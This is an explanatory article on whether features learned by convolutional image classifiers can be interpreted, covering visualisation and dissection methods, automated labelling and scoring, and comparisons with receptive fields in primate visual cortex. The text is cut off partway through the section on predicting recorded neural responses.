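# Can the features learned by convolutional networks be interpreted, and how are such claims tested?

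## What is a feature in a convolutional network, and what would it mean to interpret one?

A convolutional neural network is a program that passes an image through a stack of layers to produce a score for each class it can assign. Each layer compares small patches of its input with small patterns of numbers and passes the results to the next layer. The network learns these patterns through training, which starts from random numbers, runs the network on labelled photographs and adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error. These networks were used to recognise handwritten digits in the 1990s. From 2012 they dominated image classification, until transformers, a newer design, began to replace them in some uses.

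Many learned patterns respond to things a person can recognise, such as an edge, a curve or a dog's head. Researchers disagree about how significant this is. In *Zoom In*, an essay on one image classifier, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) argue that the typical element of a network is understandable with enough study. They also report that many of their colleagues are deeply sceptical and regard earlier examples as mistakes. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about what "understandable" means.

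### From pixels to class scores

A black-and-white image is a grid of numbers, say 0 for black and 1 for white. A filter is a much smaller grid of weights. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products.

A 3×3 filter whose rows are all (−1, 0, 1) responds to vertical edges with the bright side on the right. On a patch whose columns are 0, 0 and 1, each row contributes (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, and the three rows add up to 3. On a uniform patch, the left column cancels the right one and the result is 0. A horizontal edge also gives 0, because the left and right pixels in each row are equal. But the response is graded. A diagonal edge with rows (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1) gives 2, and a faint vertical edge whose bright column is only 0.2 gives 0.6.

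A convolutional layer slides each filter across the whole image and records the result at every position in a grid called a feature map. For example, suppose a 3×3 filter subtracts the sum of the left column of pixels from the sum of the right column. If an image is six pixels wide, with a dark left half (0s) and a bright right half (1s), every row of the feature map is 0, 3, 3, 0. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, point out that each output depends on only a few inputs and that the same weights are reused at every location. Because of this reuse, a filter can be described as one detector. A unit (or neuron) is one channel of a layer, meaning one filter together with its feature map, and its activation is the number it outputs at a given position.

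A colour image has three channels, and a deep layer may have hundreds. Each filter has a separate small grid of weights for every input channel, and the layer adds up the results. A layer that turns two input channels into three output channels with 3×3 filters has 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 weights. Only the first layer's filters can be viewed directly as small pictures, because the weights in later layers apply to the outputs of other units rather than to pixels.

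After the convolution, the network adds a constant to each result and replaces every negative number with zero. The second step is called rectification, or ReLU. The mirror image of the edge above, bright on the left, gives −3, which becomes 0. To detect that edge too, the network needs another unit.

Pooling then shrinks the maps by replacing each small window with its maximum or average. Dumoulin and Visin describe the effect as invariance to small shifts. If the edge in the six-pixel image moves one pixel to the right, the row of the map changes from 0, 3, 3, 0 to 0, 0, 3, 3, but the maximum over the whole row is still 3. With windows two wide, the pooled row changes from 3, 3 to 0, 3, so a single small pooling step gives only part of that invariance.

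Each further layer widens the receptive field, the part of the image that can affect a unit. Two 3×3 convolutions in a row give a field 5 pixels wide, and three give 7. A 2×2 pooling step that moves two pixels at a time, placed between two 3×3 convolutions, makes it 8. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the general formula for a network with a single path from input to output:

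r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ ⋯ sₗ₋₁

Here kₗ is the filter width in layer l and the s terms are the step sizes (strides) of the layers before it. They calculate final receptive fields of 195 pixels for AlexNet, 212 for VGG-16 and 483 for ResNet-50, and in the most recent networks they examined, the field usually covers the whole image. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the influence of pixels follows a bell curve and occupies only a fraction of the calculated field. The calculated field therefore sets only an outer limit on where the cause of an activation can lie.

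At the end, the network flattens or averages the last feature maps into one list of numbers. Each class has its own weight for every number on the list, and the class score is the weighted sum. Softmax then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials to turn the scores into probabilities.

Most of the research on these features uses networks trained on ImageNet. According to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, this collection held 14,197,122 labelled images under 21,841 concepts in August 2014. The yearly challenge used 1,000 of those concepts as classes, with one correct label per image. The choice of classes matters for what a network learns. Olah and colleagues put the number of dog varieties among them at about a hundred, and they accordingly found a large number of dog-related units.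 Four networks recur in this literature:

- AlexNet (2012) has eight trainable layers. It missed the right label with all five of its best guesses on 16% of the challenge images, against 26% for the next best entry.
- VGG (2014) stacks many 3×3 convolutions in a single path.
- InceptionV1 (2014) runs filters of several sizes side by side and joins their feature maps. It is the network in *Zoom In*.
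- ResNet (2015) adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, which makes much deeper networks trainable.

Training produces filters fairly similar to the hand-made edge filter. AlexNet, which was trained only to reduce classification error, has 96 filters of 11×11 pixels in its first layer. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes them as detectors of oriented edges and frequencies, and of blobs of opposed colours.

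### Units and directions

A feature is a property of the image that some part of the network responds to. That part need not be a single unit. Olah and colleagues instead use "feature" to mean the response itself, and call it "meaningful" when it tracks a property that someone can describe in words.

At any one position, a layer with 512 units outputs 512 numbers, which define a point in a 512-dimensional activation space with one axis per unit. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of units, and a single unit is the direction with all its weight on one axis. A combination can respond most strongly to a pattern that none of its units responds to most strongly. For example, a second filter with rows (−1, −1, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) detects horizontal edges. If we add its activation to that of the vertical-edge filter, a vertical edge gives 3 + 0, a horizontal edge gives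 0 + 3, and the diagonal edge from before gives 2 + 2, which is the highest sum.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested whether individual units, the axes of a layer's activation space, are more meaningful than other directions in that space. For a handwritten-digit network and AlexNet, they picked the images that most strongly activated a given unit, using images the network had not trained on, and did the same for random directions. In both networks, the images for a random direction appeared to have as much in common as those for a unit, so they concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole. They judged this similarity by eye. If a layer already places similar images close together, the top images for almost any direction will look alike, so their similarity would be weak evidence about both units and directions.

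Later measurements of individual units give mixed results. *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (2020) examined a face network with 512 units. The principal components of their activations, the directions along which activations vary most, could be read as identity, gender or viewpoint. If a unit specialised in one of these attributes, its axis would lie close to the matching components. No unit's axis did, and every unit mixed all three attributes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) compared switching off units with switching off random directions, and found that the damage from switching off units was more concentrated on particular classes. The difference in accuracy over all classes was small.

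These findings are compatible, since a unit can matter to a few classes in particular without standing for any one attribute. There is also reason to expect units to be somewhat special, because rectification acts on each unit separately, so rotating the axes beforehand would change what the layer computes. As a working rule, Olah and colleagues treat features as directions, which are often single units, and consider other combinations worth studying mainly where a unit is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. Work on language models has arrived at much the same idea, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents as the linear representation hypothesis.

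A researcher who can choose any direction in a 512-dimensional space has far more chances of finding something that fits a description than one who examines only the individual units. A direction found this way therefore needs to be checked on images that were not used in the search.

### Four claims that often run together

Suppose someone reports that a unit in a middle layer is a stripe detector. This could mean any of the following:

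1. Description: words such as "stripes" correctly say what the unit responds to.
2. Prediction: a person can tell in advance how strongly it will respond to a new image.
3. Effect: the unit makes a difference to how the network classifies images.
4. Explanation: the unit accounts for a particular decision, such as the label "zebra" on one photograph.

**Description** of a unit as a stripe detector needs evidence that images with stripes activate it and images without stripes do not. Researchers often add feature visualisation, in which an optimiser synthesises an image that makes the unit respond strongly. Several descriptions usually fit the same images. Photographs of dogs also show fur, for example, and Olah and colleagues complain that people lack clear language for the difference between "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" and "an object detector". Testing whether a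 unit detects dogs or fur requires images that show one without the other, such as a bronze dog or a fur rug.

To test a description by **prediction**, people use it to predict the unit's response to new images, including some that excite the unit only moderately, and their score is compared with chance. Even a correct description can lead to wrong predictions. "Vertical edge, bright on the right" is accurate for the filter worked out above, but anyone relying on those words would rank the faint vertical edge above the sharp diagonal one, while the filter gives the vertical edge 0.6 and the diagonal one 2. Szegedy and colleagues warn that a unit's top images do not explain its behaviour on other inputs. They altered photographs by amounts that are hard to see, averaging about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and AlexNet labelled the results as ostriches. Class scores are also outputs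 of the network, and nobody who looked at those pictures would have predicted them.

Testing whether a unit has an **effect** on the network's output requires an intervention, because a unit can respond reliably to stripes while the next layer gives it a weight of zero. The usual intervention is ablation, which means switching the unit off and measuring what changes. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) does this by setting a unit's entire feature map to zero. In its experiments, fixing the map at its average value harmed accuracy more than setting it to zero, so the size of the measured effect depends partly on what replaces the unit's activity. Ablation can measure a unit's effect even if nobody can describe what the unit responds to, so a large effect is not evidence that the label "stripes" is right.

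**Explanation** of a single classification requires intervening on the feature in that particular image. Suppose a network's score for zebra exceeds its score for horse by 2 × stripes + 1.5 × savanna − 1. For a zebra in a zoo, with stripes at 1 and savanna at 0, zebra leads by 1. Switching off the stripe unit changes the lead to −1, so the label becomes horse. Across a test set with many such pictures, the unit clearly affects the classification. But for a zebra in deep shade on the savanna, with stripes at 0.1 and savanna at 1, the lead is 0.7, and it is still 0.5 without the stripe unit. The stripes therefore don't explain why the network chose "zebra" for this photograph, even though the description, the predictions and the average effect may all be correct.

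Ablation can also lead to the opposite error, making a relevant feature look irrelevant. If two units both respond to stripes, each with weight 2, the zoo zebra has a lead of 3. Removing either unit alone leaves a lead of 1 and the label doesn't change, so two separate ablations suggest that stripes are irrelevant. Removing both units reduces the lead to −1, which changes the label.

Even careful work tends to cover only part of this list. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that certain InceptionV1 units detect curves. Synthesised images and real photographs that excite these units both contain curves. The units respond as expected to artificially drawn curves, and when a photograph is rotated, the response passes from one unit in the family to the next. The other three arguments are based on how earlier units build the detector, which later units use it, and how closely a version with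 hand-set weights imitates it. Together, the arguments strongly support the description and give decent support for prediction, though the people making the predictions were specialists who had studied the units. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that some other rare stimulus might also excite the units. The evidence covers the units' effect on later units, but not on the class scores or on the label the network gives a particular photograph.

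### Reading a trained network, or training a readable one

All of this involves searching for features in a network whose weights are already fixed, and the search can fail because training never rewarded features a person could name. The alternative is to train the network to be readable. Ordinary training minimises a classification error E, while training for readability minimises something like E + λP. Here P is a penalty on whatever makes the network hard to read, such as having many units active at once, and λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for readability. Olah and colleagues mention both approaches as possible remedies for polysemantic units, either "unfolding" a finished network into purer features or training networks that do not develop such units.

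Studying a finished classifier provides evidence about the network people already use. Training with a penalty that encourages tidy features produces a new network, and its features are no evidence that the old one had them. Sparse autoencoders fall between these two approaches. They are separate networks trained to represent an unchanged classifier's activations with a few active elements from a larger set. Anyone who uses one has to show that this representation still matches what the classifier computes.

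Networks designed to be readable also need to be tested. A penalty on the number of active units does not measure whether those units are meaningful. Training can satisfy it with units that rarely respond but still cannot be described, or with describable units that the final layer barely uses.

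## How do researchers find out what a unit responds to?

The simplest way to study a unit is to run a large set of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate it most. Researchers usually crop each of these photographs to the receptive field at the position where the unit responded most. If the top nine crops all show keyboards, a reasonable first guess is that the unit responds to keyboards.

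Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, point out some problems with interpreting a unit from the images that activate it most. It is unclear how many images to keep or how to work out what they have in common, and perhaps only a small part of each image causes the activation. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, give an example from the fifth layer of a network similar to AlexNet. The patches that most activated one unit seemed to have little in common because the objects in the foreground were all different, but the unit was responding to the grass behind them.

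### Projecting an activation back to pixels

Zeiler and Fergus found the grass with a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs the layers of the original network in reverse. They passed a photograph through the network, picked one activation, set all the others in its layer to zero and sent the result back down. At each layer, the deconvnet carries out three operations:

1. Unpooling puts each value back where the maximum was. Pooling loses that position, so a "switch" records it on the way up. If a window held 2 and 5, pooling passes on 5, and unpooling gives back 0 and 5.
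2. Rectification sets negative values to zero.
3. Filtering applies the layer's filters in reverse. An activation of 5 paints a copy of the filter, multiplied by 5, onto the layer below.

The filters are the same for every photograph, so the switches are mainly what tie the reconstruction to a particular one. This probably explains why the method does not always work well in networks without max-pooling, as *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports. The paper proposes an alternative, guided backpropagation, which uses the pattern of active units from the forward pass instead of switches.

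Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, showed that a deconvnet nearly computes a gradient, which lists how much the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The two differ only at rectification, where the gradient is blocked wherever the forward value was negative, while the deconvnet blocks negative values in the signal being passed back toward the image.

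In Zeiler and Fergus's reconstructions, second-layer units responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and third-layer units to text and to textures such as mesh. Dog faces and birds' legs appeared in the fourth layer, and whole keyboards and dogs in varied poses in the fifth. The reconstructions also revealed artefacts in AlexNet's second layer, which Zeiler and Fergus attributed to the first layer's large step size. They halved the step, shrank the first-layer filters from 11×11 to 7×7, and got a more accurate classifier.

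"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" checks its reconstructions by sliding a grey square across test photographs and recording the activity of the strongest feature map in layer 5. In the three examples shown, activity fell sharply when the square covered the structure that appeared in the reconstruction. Three photographs are a small sample, but the test does intervene on the image. In one photograph, the strongest map responded to text on a car, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

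### Synthesising an image

A deconvnet needs a photograph to start from. Erhan and colleagues had already found a way to do without one, which they called activation maximisation. They looked for the image x that gives the highest activation h(x) among all images of a fixed norm ρ, the norm being the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values:

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

To find an image that strongly activates a unit, researchers start from random pixels and compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to them. They change the image slightly in that direction, rescale it to a fixed norm, and repeat until the activation hardly rises any more. Without the rescaling, raising the contrast could increase the activation indefinitely. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

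Among patches of equal norm, a single linear filter responds most strongly to a scaled copy of itself. For example, an edge filter with three rows of (−1, 0, 1) gives 3 on a patch with columns of 0, 0 and 1, which has norm √3. The patch of that norm with the highest response has columns of about −0.71, 0 and 0.71 and gives 4.24. If 0 is black, the left column of this patch is darker than black, so no photograph could contain it. Erhan and colleagues tried keeping pixel values between 0 and 1 for handwritten digits, but got worse results.

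They tested the method on small images of digits and natural scenes, using two older, non-convolutional kinds of network. For a given unit, most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern. They also fed each unit's pattern to the other units and found that the patterns were mostly specific to the units they came from.

Simonyan and colleagues brought the method to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They maximised a class score and replaced the fixed norm with a penalty. For any activation a(I) of an image I, the objective and the update step are:

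maximise a(I) − λ‖I‖²

I ← I + η(∇a(I) − 2λI)

Here ∇a(I) is the gradient, η is the step size and λ is the strength of the penalty. For the linear edge filter with λ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, a search that starts from an all-zero image gives 0.1 times the filter after one step, 0.19 times the filter after two, and eventually converges to the filter itself. Doubling λ would halve the contrast of the final image.

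Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score before softmax, because an optimiser can raise a class's probability just by lowering the scores of other classes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better images this way, though they suggest the reason may be that softmax is harder to optimise through.

#### What the regularisers add

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that optimising an image without further constraints fills it with noise and fine repeating patterns, yet the unit responds to it strongly. They link these patterns to adversarial examples, such as the altered photographs that AlexNet labelled as ostriches. They do not fully understand the cause, but pooling and convolutions with a step size above 1 seem to play an important part, since both produce a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

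A penalty on squared pixel values does little about this. The pixel rows (1, −1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1, 1) both have squares that add up to 4, although the first is the finest possible checkerboard and the second is a single edge. The differences between neighbouring pixels add up to 6 in the first row and 2 in the second, so a penalty on those differences favours the edge. Researchers call such constraints regularisers, and each one makes the result look more like what its designer expects an image to be:

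- A penalty on squared pixel values adds a preference for low contrast.
- A penalty on differences between neighbours, called total variation, adds smoothness. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert credit it to Mahendran and Vedaldi, whose *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2015) treats the search as one for natural-looking images. Blurring the image at each step has a similar effect. Both also suppress real edges, which a bilateral filter, a blur that stops at edges, does better at preserving.
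- Random shifts, rotations and changes of scale before each step add a demand for stability. Noise that depends on exact pixel positions loses its effect when the image moves, so the optimiser is left with coarser patterns that still excite the unit.
- Rescaling the image's frequencies and colours to match the statistics of photographs changes the direction of each step. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether this only speeds up the search or also steers it to a different result.
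- A generator, a second network trained to produce realistic images, adds the most. The results look almost like photographs, but it may be unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the generator.

Researchers often combine several of these methods, as in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015). Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 optimization steps. Before each step, the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

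#### One picture or several

Synthesis is better than top photographs at separating what excites a unit from what merely tends to appear beside it, but it generally produces one extreme example. For one InceptionV1 unit, the synthesised image had two eyes and downward curves, so the unit seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimised several images at once to excite the unit while differing from one another. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur. The photographs that excited it were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur.

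Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) use a similar search to find changes that leave a unit's response intact. But Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warn that the reward for variety may introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, just because they make the images differ.

Activation atlases extend image synthesis from single units to averages over many activations. Separate experiments are needed to test whether people can use the synthesised pictures to predict a unit's behaviour, and whether someone could manipulate the pictures.

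### Scoring units against labelled concepts

All of these methods require a person to interpret images, which is slow and leaves room for wishful thinking. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced this judgement with a score. Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled Broden, a collection of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. In most of the images, people had marked which pixels belong to each concept.

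For each unit, the method finds the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting every position in every image. It enlarges the feature map to the size of the image and marks the pixels above the threshold. It then compares the marked region with each concept's region by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one. Suppose 60 pixels are marked, 100 belong to a dog and 40 are in both. The union is 60 + 100 − 40 = 120 pixels, so the IoU is 40/120 = 0.33. The method totals the intersections and the unions over all images before dividing. If the unit also marks 60 pixels in a second image without a dog, the score falls to 40/180 = 0.22.

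The unit gets the label of the concept with the highest IoU, and counts as a detector if that score exceeds 0.04. This cutoff is lenient, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share only about 8% of their pixels. But the activation threshold, which determines where a unit counts as active, also limits its score. A unit that is active on 0.5% of pixels can score at most about 0.5/5 = 0.1 for a concept that covers 5% of them.

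A unit can also be a useful detector despite a low score. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) used a similar method, with a threshold of 1%, on a VGG-16 network trained to classify scenes. One unit had an IoU of only 0.09 for airplanes, but its peak activation alone separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet photographs with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

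#### How many units match a concept

Bau, Zhou and colleagues asked people to check the unit labels for an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of scene photographs. They first selected the units for which people had agreed on a description. Other raters then looked at each unit's top patches and judged whether the automatic label and the human-written one fitted most of the patches.

| Layer | Units with an agreed description | Automatic label accepted | Human label accepted |
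|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 37% | 82% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 56% | 76% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 54% | 83% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 59% | 82% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 71% | 91% |

Raters confirmed an automatic label for about 22% of all units in the first layer and 54% in the fifth (the product of the first two percentages in each row). *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports 36 colour units among the 57 in the first layer and 114 object units among the 194 in the fifth.

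Some of the failures occur because the unit's concept is missing from Broden, which lowers its score. In other cases, the method and people describe the same pattern differently, as when the method labeled one unit "crosswalk" and people had written "horizontal lines".

Zhou and colleagues compared networks by counting the different concepts that units in the last convolutional layer matched, so ten units that matched dogs would count once. ResNet matched the most concepts, followed by DenseNet (a network whose layers each receive the outputs of all earlier ones), VGG, GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) and AlexNet. VGG matched the most per unit. In the scene-trained VGG-16 that Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied, the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Each unit gets only one label, so at least 93 of the layer's 512 units, or 18%,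 matched a concept.

Training also affects how many detectors a network has. Networks trained on scenes had more than those trained on ImageNet, perhaps because a scene contains several objects. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, sharply reduced the number of concepts AlexNet's units matched but left its accuracy almost unchanged (50.5% against about 50.0%), so a network can classify equally well with units that are much harder to label.

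#### Rotating the activation space

Bau, Zhou and colleagues also used the score to test Szegedy and colleagues' claim that single units are no more meaningful than random directions. They took the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth layer and rotated the activation space at random, so that each new axis was a mixture of the old units. A rotation loses no information, so if the next layer first undoes it, the network's outputs are exactly the same. If Szegedy and colleagues were right, the new axes should match about as many concepts as the old ones.

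The rotated units matched 80% fewer concepts than the original units, and the number fell steadily as the rotation increased. Zhou and colleagues then retrained the layers above, once on rotated activations and once on unrotated ones. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7% on the rotated activations and to 51.9% on the unrotated ones, so the rotated activations were practically as useful for classification.

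Measuring IoU over the whole collection gives better evidence than comparing top images by eye, which can mislead. Zhou and colleagues found that the top patches for one mixture of units looked like a consistent head detector, but the mixture's IoU over the collection was lower than that of the best single unit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert similarly found that random directions often seemed interpretable in synthesised images, but less often than units did.

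The experiment compares units only with random directions, so a direction found by searching could still match a concept better than any unit does.

### Labels from language models

Network Dissection needs a collection of images in which people have outlined every concept. Newer methods avoid this by using models trained on both images and text. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) uses CLIP, which turns images and phrases into lists of numbers. The inner product of an image's list and a phrase's list is a score that is high when the phrase fits the image. The method calculates this score for every image and every phrase in a vocabulary, records the unit's average activation on each image, and picks the phrase whose scores are most similar to the activations. Suppose a unit's average activation is 5 on a zebra, 4 on a striped shirt and 0 on a horse. If "stripes" scores 0.30, 0.28 and 0.15 on these images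 and "animal" scores 0.28, 0.12 and 0.29, the method chooses "stripes".

Other systems write their own descriptions of what a unit responds to. MILAN (2022) is a captioning model trained on descriptions that people wrote. MAIA (2024) gives a language model tools to select, generate and edit images, so it can run small experiments on a unit.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler loop. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the program records the unit's average activation. The language model receives the scores and proposes another concept. After ten rounds, it also suggests a more general concept based on the three highest-scoring ones, and the concept with the highest score becomes the label. In one case, the first guess was "pool table", but the unit responded more strongly to "weightlifting".

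#### Scoring the labels

Developers long evaluated labelling methods in different ways, so their results were hard to compare. A common test compared a unit's label with people's descriptions of the images that activate the unit most. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) object in *CoSy* that this measures how well the label fits those images, which may not represent the unit's overall behaviour.

The CoSy test checks a unit's proposed label by generating images of what the label describes and comparing the unit's activations on them with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs. One score, the AUC, compares every generated image with every control image and gives the share of pairs in which the generated image activates the unit more. A perfect score is 1, and 0.5 is chance. If the control images give activations of 1, 2 and 3 and the generated images give 2.5 and 4, the generated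 image activates the unit more in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. The other score, the mean activation difference, subtracts the average control activation from the average generated-image activation and divides the result by the standard deviation of the control activations. In this example, it is (3.25 − 2)/1 = 1.25.

Kopf and colleagues checked the scores on output units, whose correct labels are known. For ResNet-18, true class names had an average AUC of 0.98 and random ones 0.47. Labels for lower layers generally scored worse than those for higher layers. Some of that gap could come from the image generator, which may have more trouble drawing low-level patterns from a phrase. The team used object and scene classes to check how closely its pictures resemble photographs, so those checks don't settle how well it draws such patterns.

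Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with three earlier methods on 100 units near the end of each network. INVERT builds labels from logical combinations of known concepts, and Describe-and-Dissect has a language model summarise captions of the top image crops. The comparison also included a second measure, the correlation between a unit's activation on each image and how well the label fits that image according to SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. These are the results for ResNet-50:

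| Method | AUC, ImageNet | AUC, Places365 | Correlation, ImageNet | Correlation, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.081 | 0.036 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.048 | 0.016 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.066 | 0.057 |

LINE leads in AUC partly because it chooses labels the same way CoSy scores them, by how strongly their generated pictures activate the unit. On the correlation measure, which does not use generated pictures, LINE still leads for the network trained on ImageNet but falls behind Describe-and-Dissect for the one trained on Places365.

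### Weak and moderate activations

The correlations are also tiny for every method, even where the AUC is close to perfect. A label can therefore pass CoSy with very little evidence that it predicts how strongly the unit responds to ordinary photographs. The low correlations don't prove the labels wrong, because most images have nothing to do with any given label, and SigLIP's scores vary among those images for reasons unrelated to the unit.

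Nearly all the methods share this weakness because they concentrate on strong activations. Top images come from the extreme end of a unit's activation range, and synthesised images often produce stronger activations than any image in the data. Network Dissection treats the lower 99.5% of a unit's activations alike. CLIP-Dissect uses the activations on every image, but its similarity measure can still give most of the weight to the strongest.

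Suppose a unit's activation is 10 for dog faces, 6 for cars and 0 for everything else. The top images all show dogs, and so does the synthesised image. If the control photographs contain no dogs, the label "dog face" gets an AUC of 1, because 10 is higher than both 6 and 0. But anyone relying on that label would wrongly expect no response to cars. A researcher would find that response only by also looking at photographs from the middle of the unit's range.

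## Do learned features resemble receptive fields in the visual cortex?

Neuroscientists studied what single cells respond to long before anyone trained a convolutional network, and they too began with the stimuli that excite a cell most. Some of the cells they described, especially those that respond to edges, are now textbook examples. If the units of a trained network match these cells, the same descriptions might apply to the units. This argument works only if the match is close and neuroscientists understand the cells themselves.

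### Simple cells, complex cells and the Gabor function

Visual signals enter the cortex at the primary visual cortex, or V1. In primates, the pathway that supports object recognition then runs through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Receptive fields get larger from one area to the next, and cells respond to more complicated patterns. For example, selectivity for natural texture is weak in V1 but substantial in V2, as Ziemba, Goris and colleagues (2024) note in *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys*. Some IT cells respond mainly to faces.

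David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in V1 that respond to edges at one orientation. A simple cell responds only if the edge lies at the right position in its receptive field, while a complex cell tolerates small shifts. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell combines simple cells that share an orientation but differ slightly in position. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) traces the layered design of object-recognition networks back to this idea. Pooling gives a network a similar tolerance to small shifts.

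The usual mathematical description of a simple cell's receptive field is the Gabor function, a wave that fades out under a bell curve:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx′/λ + φ)

x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ,  y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ

The angle θ rotates the whole pattern. The wavelength λ (unrelated to the penalty strength λ used earlier) sets the width of the stripes, and the phase φ sets where the light and dark stripes fall under the bell. σ sets the bell's width, and γ sets how elongated it is. With θ = 0, λ = 4 pixels, σ = 2 and φ = −90°, the middle row has the values −0.88, 0 and 0.88 at x = −1, 0 and 1, which is nearly the edge filter (−1, 0, 1). Changing φ to 0 gives −0.61, 0, 1, 0 and −0.61 from x = −2 to 2, which detects a bright line with dark areas on both sides.

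The standard model of a complex cell squares the outputs of two such filters, a quarter of a wavelength apart, and adds them. Suppose a striped pattern gives outputs of 1 and 0, so the sum is 1. If the stripes shift by an eighth of a wavelength, both outputs are about 0.71, and the squares still add to 1. The output of a simple cell with the first filter would fall from 1 to 0.71 after the same shift, and to 0 after a shift of a quarter of a wavelength.

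Many first-layer filters in trained networks look like Gabor functions with various orientations, wavelengths and phases. The usual example is AlexNet, which learned oriented edge filters without training on brain recordings. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) list further resemblances in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, including units that respond to a spot with a contrasting surround, colour-contrast units, and edge detectors that combine into curve detectors.

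Many V1 cells are neither simple nor complex, and the classical models often fail to predict their responses to natural images, as *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* points out. In *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization*, Wu, Rockwell and colleagues compared models of macaque V1 cells using recordings of the cells' responses to up to 9,500 bars, curves, corners and crosses. Models that started from a varied set of filters, including corners and curves, predicted the responses better than models that started from Gabor filters. The advantage was larger for cells that earlier work had found selective for complex shapes.

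### Predicting recorded responses

Researchers can compare a unit's filter with a receptive field by eye only in the first layer. For later layers, they show the same images to an animal and a network. They fit a weighted sum of one layer's activations to each recorded cell's responses to some of the images, then use it to predict the cell's responses to the rest. The network's own weights stay fixed, so the fit can only combine features the network already has.

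Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, did this for 166 V1 cells in two awake macaques. The animals saw 1,450 photographs, and textures synthesised from them, for 60 milliseconds each. The network was VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-16, and the predicted firing rate for image x was

r(x) = exp(wᵀΦ(x) + b)

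Here Φ(x) is the list of a layer's activations, w contains one weight per activation, b is a constant, and the exponential keeps the rate positive. In the layer that worked best, each cell needs 25,600 weights, far more than there were images, so an unrestricted fit would partly reproduce noise. Cadena and colleagues therefore added penalties that favour few non-zero weights, weights that vary smoothly across neighbouring positions, and few feature maps.

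A cell's response varies even when the same image returns, and no model of the image can predict that part. They therefore scored the fraction of explainable variance explained:

FEV = 1 − (mean squared error − noise variance) / (total variance − noise variance)

If a cell's responses have a variance of 10, of which 6 is noise, a model with a mean squared error of 8 scores 1 − (8 − 6)/(10 − 6) = 0.5, though it explains only 20% of the raw variance.

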